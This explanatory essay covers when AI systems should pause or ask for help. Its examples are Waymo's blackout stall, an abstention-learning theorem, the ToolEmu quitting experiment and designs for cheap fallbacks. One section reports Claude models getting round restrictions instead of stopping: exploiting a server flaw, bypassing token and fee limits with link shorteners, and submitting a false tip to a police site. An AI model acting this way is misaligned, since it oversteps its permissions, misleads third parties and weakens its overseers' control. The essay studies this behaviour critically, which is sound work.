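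The SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reports that the surge also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for emergency services. At a later hearing, Waymo apologised, and both sides agreed that the city's emergency crews had to move too many disabled cars. According to a post from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

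Waiting for an answer is usually safe for one car on a quiet street. But suppose 30 people each answer two requests a minute, or 60 in total. If a blackout raises requests to 90 a minute, then after an hour 1,800 requests are queued and a new one waits half an hour, so even correct answers might come too late.

Waymo then paused its service in the area. It told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. This was a better fallback for a fleet than waiting at junctions, though the cars needed somewhere to park.

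### Learning with only the option to abstain

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, AISTATS 2026) shows how an agent can learn without a mentor if it always has a safe way to decline. The agent starts with a policy that worked well in training. In each of T rounds, it sees a situation and either follows that policy (*commits*) or *abstains*. Abstaining always earns 0, while committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount.

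The agent measures unfamiliarity as the distance from a point that represents its training, where committing earns a positive reward. Moving one unit of distance changes the reward for committing by at most L. The agent sees this reward, with some random error, only when it commits, so it learns nothing by abstaining. In each round:

1. If the situation is further than ln T from the training point, the agent abstains.
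2. Otherwise it looks up its past results in a small block of similar situations. If they show that committing there does harm, even after allowing for chance and for differences within the block, it abstains.
3. If they don't show this, it commits and records the result.

The agent therefore learns from its own errors, but only where they are small. With L = 1 and a million rounds, ln T is 13.8, so the agent can lose at most about 14 on one attempt. Further from familiar situations, it never tries anything, even if committing would have gone well.

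Regret here is the agent's loss compared with the best choice in every round. Its expected value is at most on the order of

(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T)

where n is how many numbers describe a situation and σ measures the random error in the rewards. The first term is the cost of learning close to the training point, and the second is what the agent gives up by abstaining far from it. Both are sublinear, but the first shrinks slowly as a share of T. With n = 1, L = 1, no random error and constants left out, it comes to 1.9 per round over a million rounds, 0.43 over a billion and 0.08 over a trillion. An agent that always abstained would lose at most 1 per round, so the bound is worthless for the shortest of these runs.

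Caution can't help if every situation is far from training. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, all at a distance of 1,000 from training, and L is 1. Committing might earn 1 every time, or it might lose 999, and the agent can find out only by committing. An agent that never commits may give up a total of 1,000, but committing even once may lose 999. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in such conditions.

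Working without a mentor requires stronger assumptions. Abstaining has to be harmless however strange the situation is, which isn't true of the power grid. The situations must also be independent draws from one unchanging distribution, whereas the mentor-based guarantees allow the distribution to change. The agent must see the rewards of its actions and know L and the size of the random error, none of which the mentor-based algorithm needs. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that real inputs may drift and that rewards may change suddenly.

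The theorem doesn't cover drift, but it is easy to work out how the algorithm would behave under it. If typical situations moved 0.1 further from the training point each year, an agent designed for a million rounds would abstain from nearly everything after about 140 years. An agent designed for a longer run would explore further out and so accept larger single losses. Liaw and Plaut point out that in this model, a long enough run can make up for any loss. That may be reasonable for money, but later successes can't reverse a patient's death.

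### Agents that could quit

In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested whether language-model agents stop when they have the option. They gave 12 models 144 tasks in ToolEmu, a test in which a language model simulates tools such as bank accounts, smart locks and health records. The users' requests are harmless but leave out something important, and the simulator creates conditions in which a careless agent is likely to do damage. Another language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

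Each model did the tasks with three prompts. The first didn't mention quitting. The second let the agent quit at any time. The third required it to quit if it couldn't rule out bad consequences for any of its possible actions, or if it lacked the information to act safely. The full version of the third prompt also included instructions not to quit if the agent had a definitely safe action or could safely find out more.

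Permission alone raised the average safety score by 0.17. The detailed instruction raised it by 0.40, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The models differed greatly:

| Model | Safety, no mention of quitting | Safety, detailed instruction | Change in helpfulness | Tasks quit with detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | −0.02 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | −0.31 | 58% |
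| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | −0.06 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | +0.03 | 0% |

In one task, the user wanted to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contained two addresses. An agent with permission to quit noticed the problem but sent the money to the first address anyway. When given the detailed instruction, the agent stopped and asked which address was right. Bonagiri and colleagues attribute results like the first to a "compulsion to act". They think the agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly, which would explain why helpfulness hardly fell.

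This is a large gain from a few sentences that anyone can add to an agent's prompt. But the safety score counts only the risks of actions the agent takes. An agent that quit immediately would presumably get a perfect safety score, even on a task with ToolEmu's simulated emergency dispatch system, where people could die if it stopped. The instruction also assumes that quitting is safe, because it tells the agent to quit when no action is safe. Plaut adds that the improvement might have come from the general reminder about safety, since no prompt urged caution without mentioning quitting.

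### Agents that found a way around

Newer agents have sometimes carried on when they should have stopped. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool.

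Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic classes most of these cases as "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". The false tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, whose job was to invent example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police.

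Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests. Even in those tests, Anthropic found that the models sometimes tried to stop the task. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the October report doesn't give the number of incidents or the share of runs affected, so the cases show that current models can behave this way, but not how often.

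A missing token or an unpaid fee is much like an unanswered question, because in both cases the AI lacks someone's permission. In the quitting experiment, the largest gains came from telling models exactly when to stop. The October cases don't contradict that, but they are a reason not to rely on the AI to choose its own fallback. Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools reliably catch these actions.

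### When pausing becomes expensive

Pausing an AI would probably do more harm after decades of use than in its first year, though nobody has measured how this changes over a century. If a hospital AI that reads scans stops in its first year, doctors can read the scans themselves, as they did the year before. After sixty years, the hospital may have no doctor who has ever read a scan unaided, and the wards may depend on instant results.

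In the earlier hospital example, asking counted as a loss of 1 unit and serious harm as a loss of 1,000, so the AI asked whenever the chance of harm exceeded one in a thousand. Suppose asking means pausing the service, and the loss from a pause grows 3% a year. After a century it is 19 units, so the AI asks only when the chance of harm exceeds about one in 52. After 234 years, the loss from a pause exceeds the loss from the harm it could prevent, so the AI never pauses, even though nobody has changed the rule or misapplied it. If the loss from serious harm grew at the same rate, the threshold would stay at one in a thousand. That may happen on a power grid, where pauses and errors both do more damage as people depend on it more, but it seems less likely for harm to a single patient.

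A fallback can also become dangerous when more systems use it. Ten robotaxis can safely stop to ask for help, but hundreds doing so can block a city. Waymo introduced its confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" during early deployment. After the blackout, it began giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". The change is sensible, but it also shows how disruptive pauses create pressure to make an AI ask less. Plaut argues that people shouldn't deploy AI in high-stakes work if they can't at least partly supervise it, but thinks commercial pressure may lead them to do so anyway.

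### Keeping pauses cheap

Engineers can design systems so that an AI can pause without causing serious harm. Grid operators commonly keep enough in reserve to cover the sudden loss of any one large power station or line. They could plan for the loss of an AI controller in the same way, by having several controllers that each run part of the grid and can cover for one another.

The backups must not share a weakness. When an earthquake struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically. But the fuel kept producing heat, the tsunami that followed knocked out nearly all the backup power for cooling, and three reactors melted down. AI controllers that were copies of one model would be poor backups for one another, because the same unfamiliar situation could stop them all.

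People also need time to take over. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected, suddenly leaving the pilots in control. They stalled the aircraft, and it hit the Atlantic less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. A grid AI could instead hand over one district at a time and keep running the others until the operators were ready. To do this, it would have to ask for help well before its fallback ran out.

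Regular rehearsals would show whether people could still cope without the AI. Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that switches off its own servers at random during working hours, so its engineers have to build services that survive this. A grid company could switch off its AI in one district for an hour each month. The operators would keep their skills, and the company could measure how long they took to take over. If the grid could run on its last approved schedule for only fifteen minutes, and the operators' time rose from five minutes to twenty over the decades, the company would know that the fallback was no longer safe and could retrain its staff before an emergency.

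This is a good answer to the argument that pausing the AI must become more disruptive, because it lets people detect the increase and act on it. It works best for systems that people can divide into parts. It also costs money every year to prepare for something that may not happen for decades, and an hour's rehearsal on a mild afternoon is weak evidence of how people would manage a week without the AI in winter. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous technology at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that after robotaxis failed in a blackout, regulators should require proof that they can handle an earthquake. A grid company could offer similar proof by having its operators run a winter evening without the AI. If they judged that too dangerous to try, they would already be too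 dependent on the AI to pause it safely.
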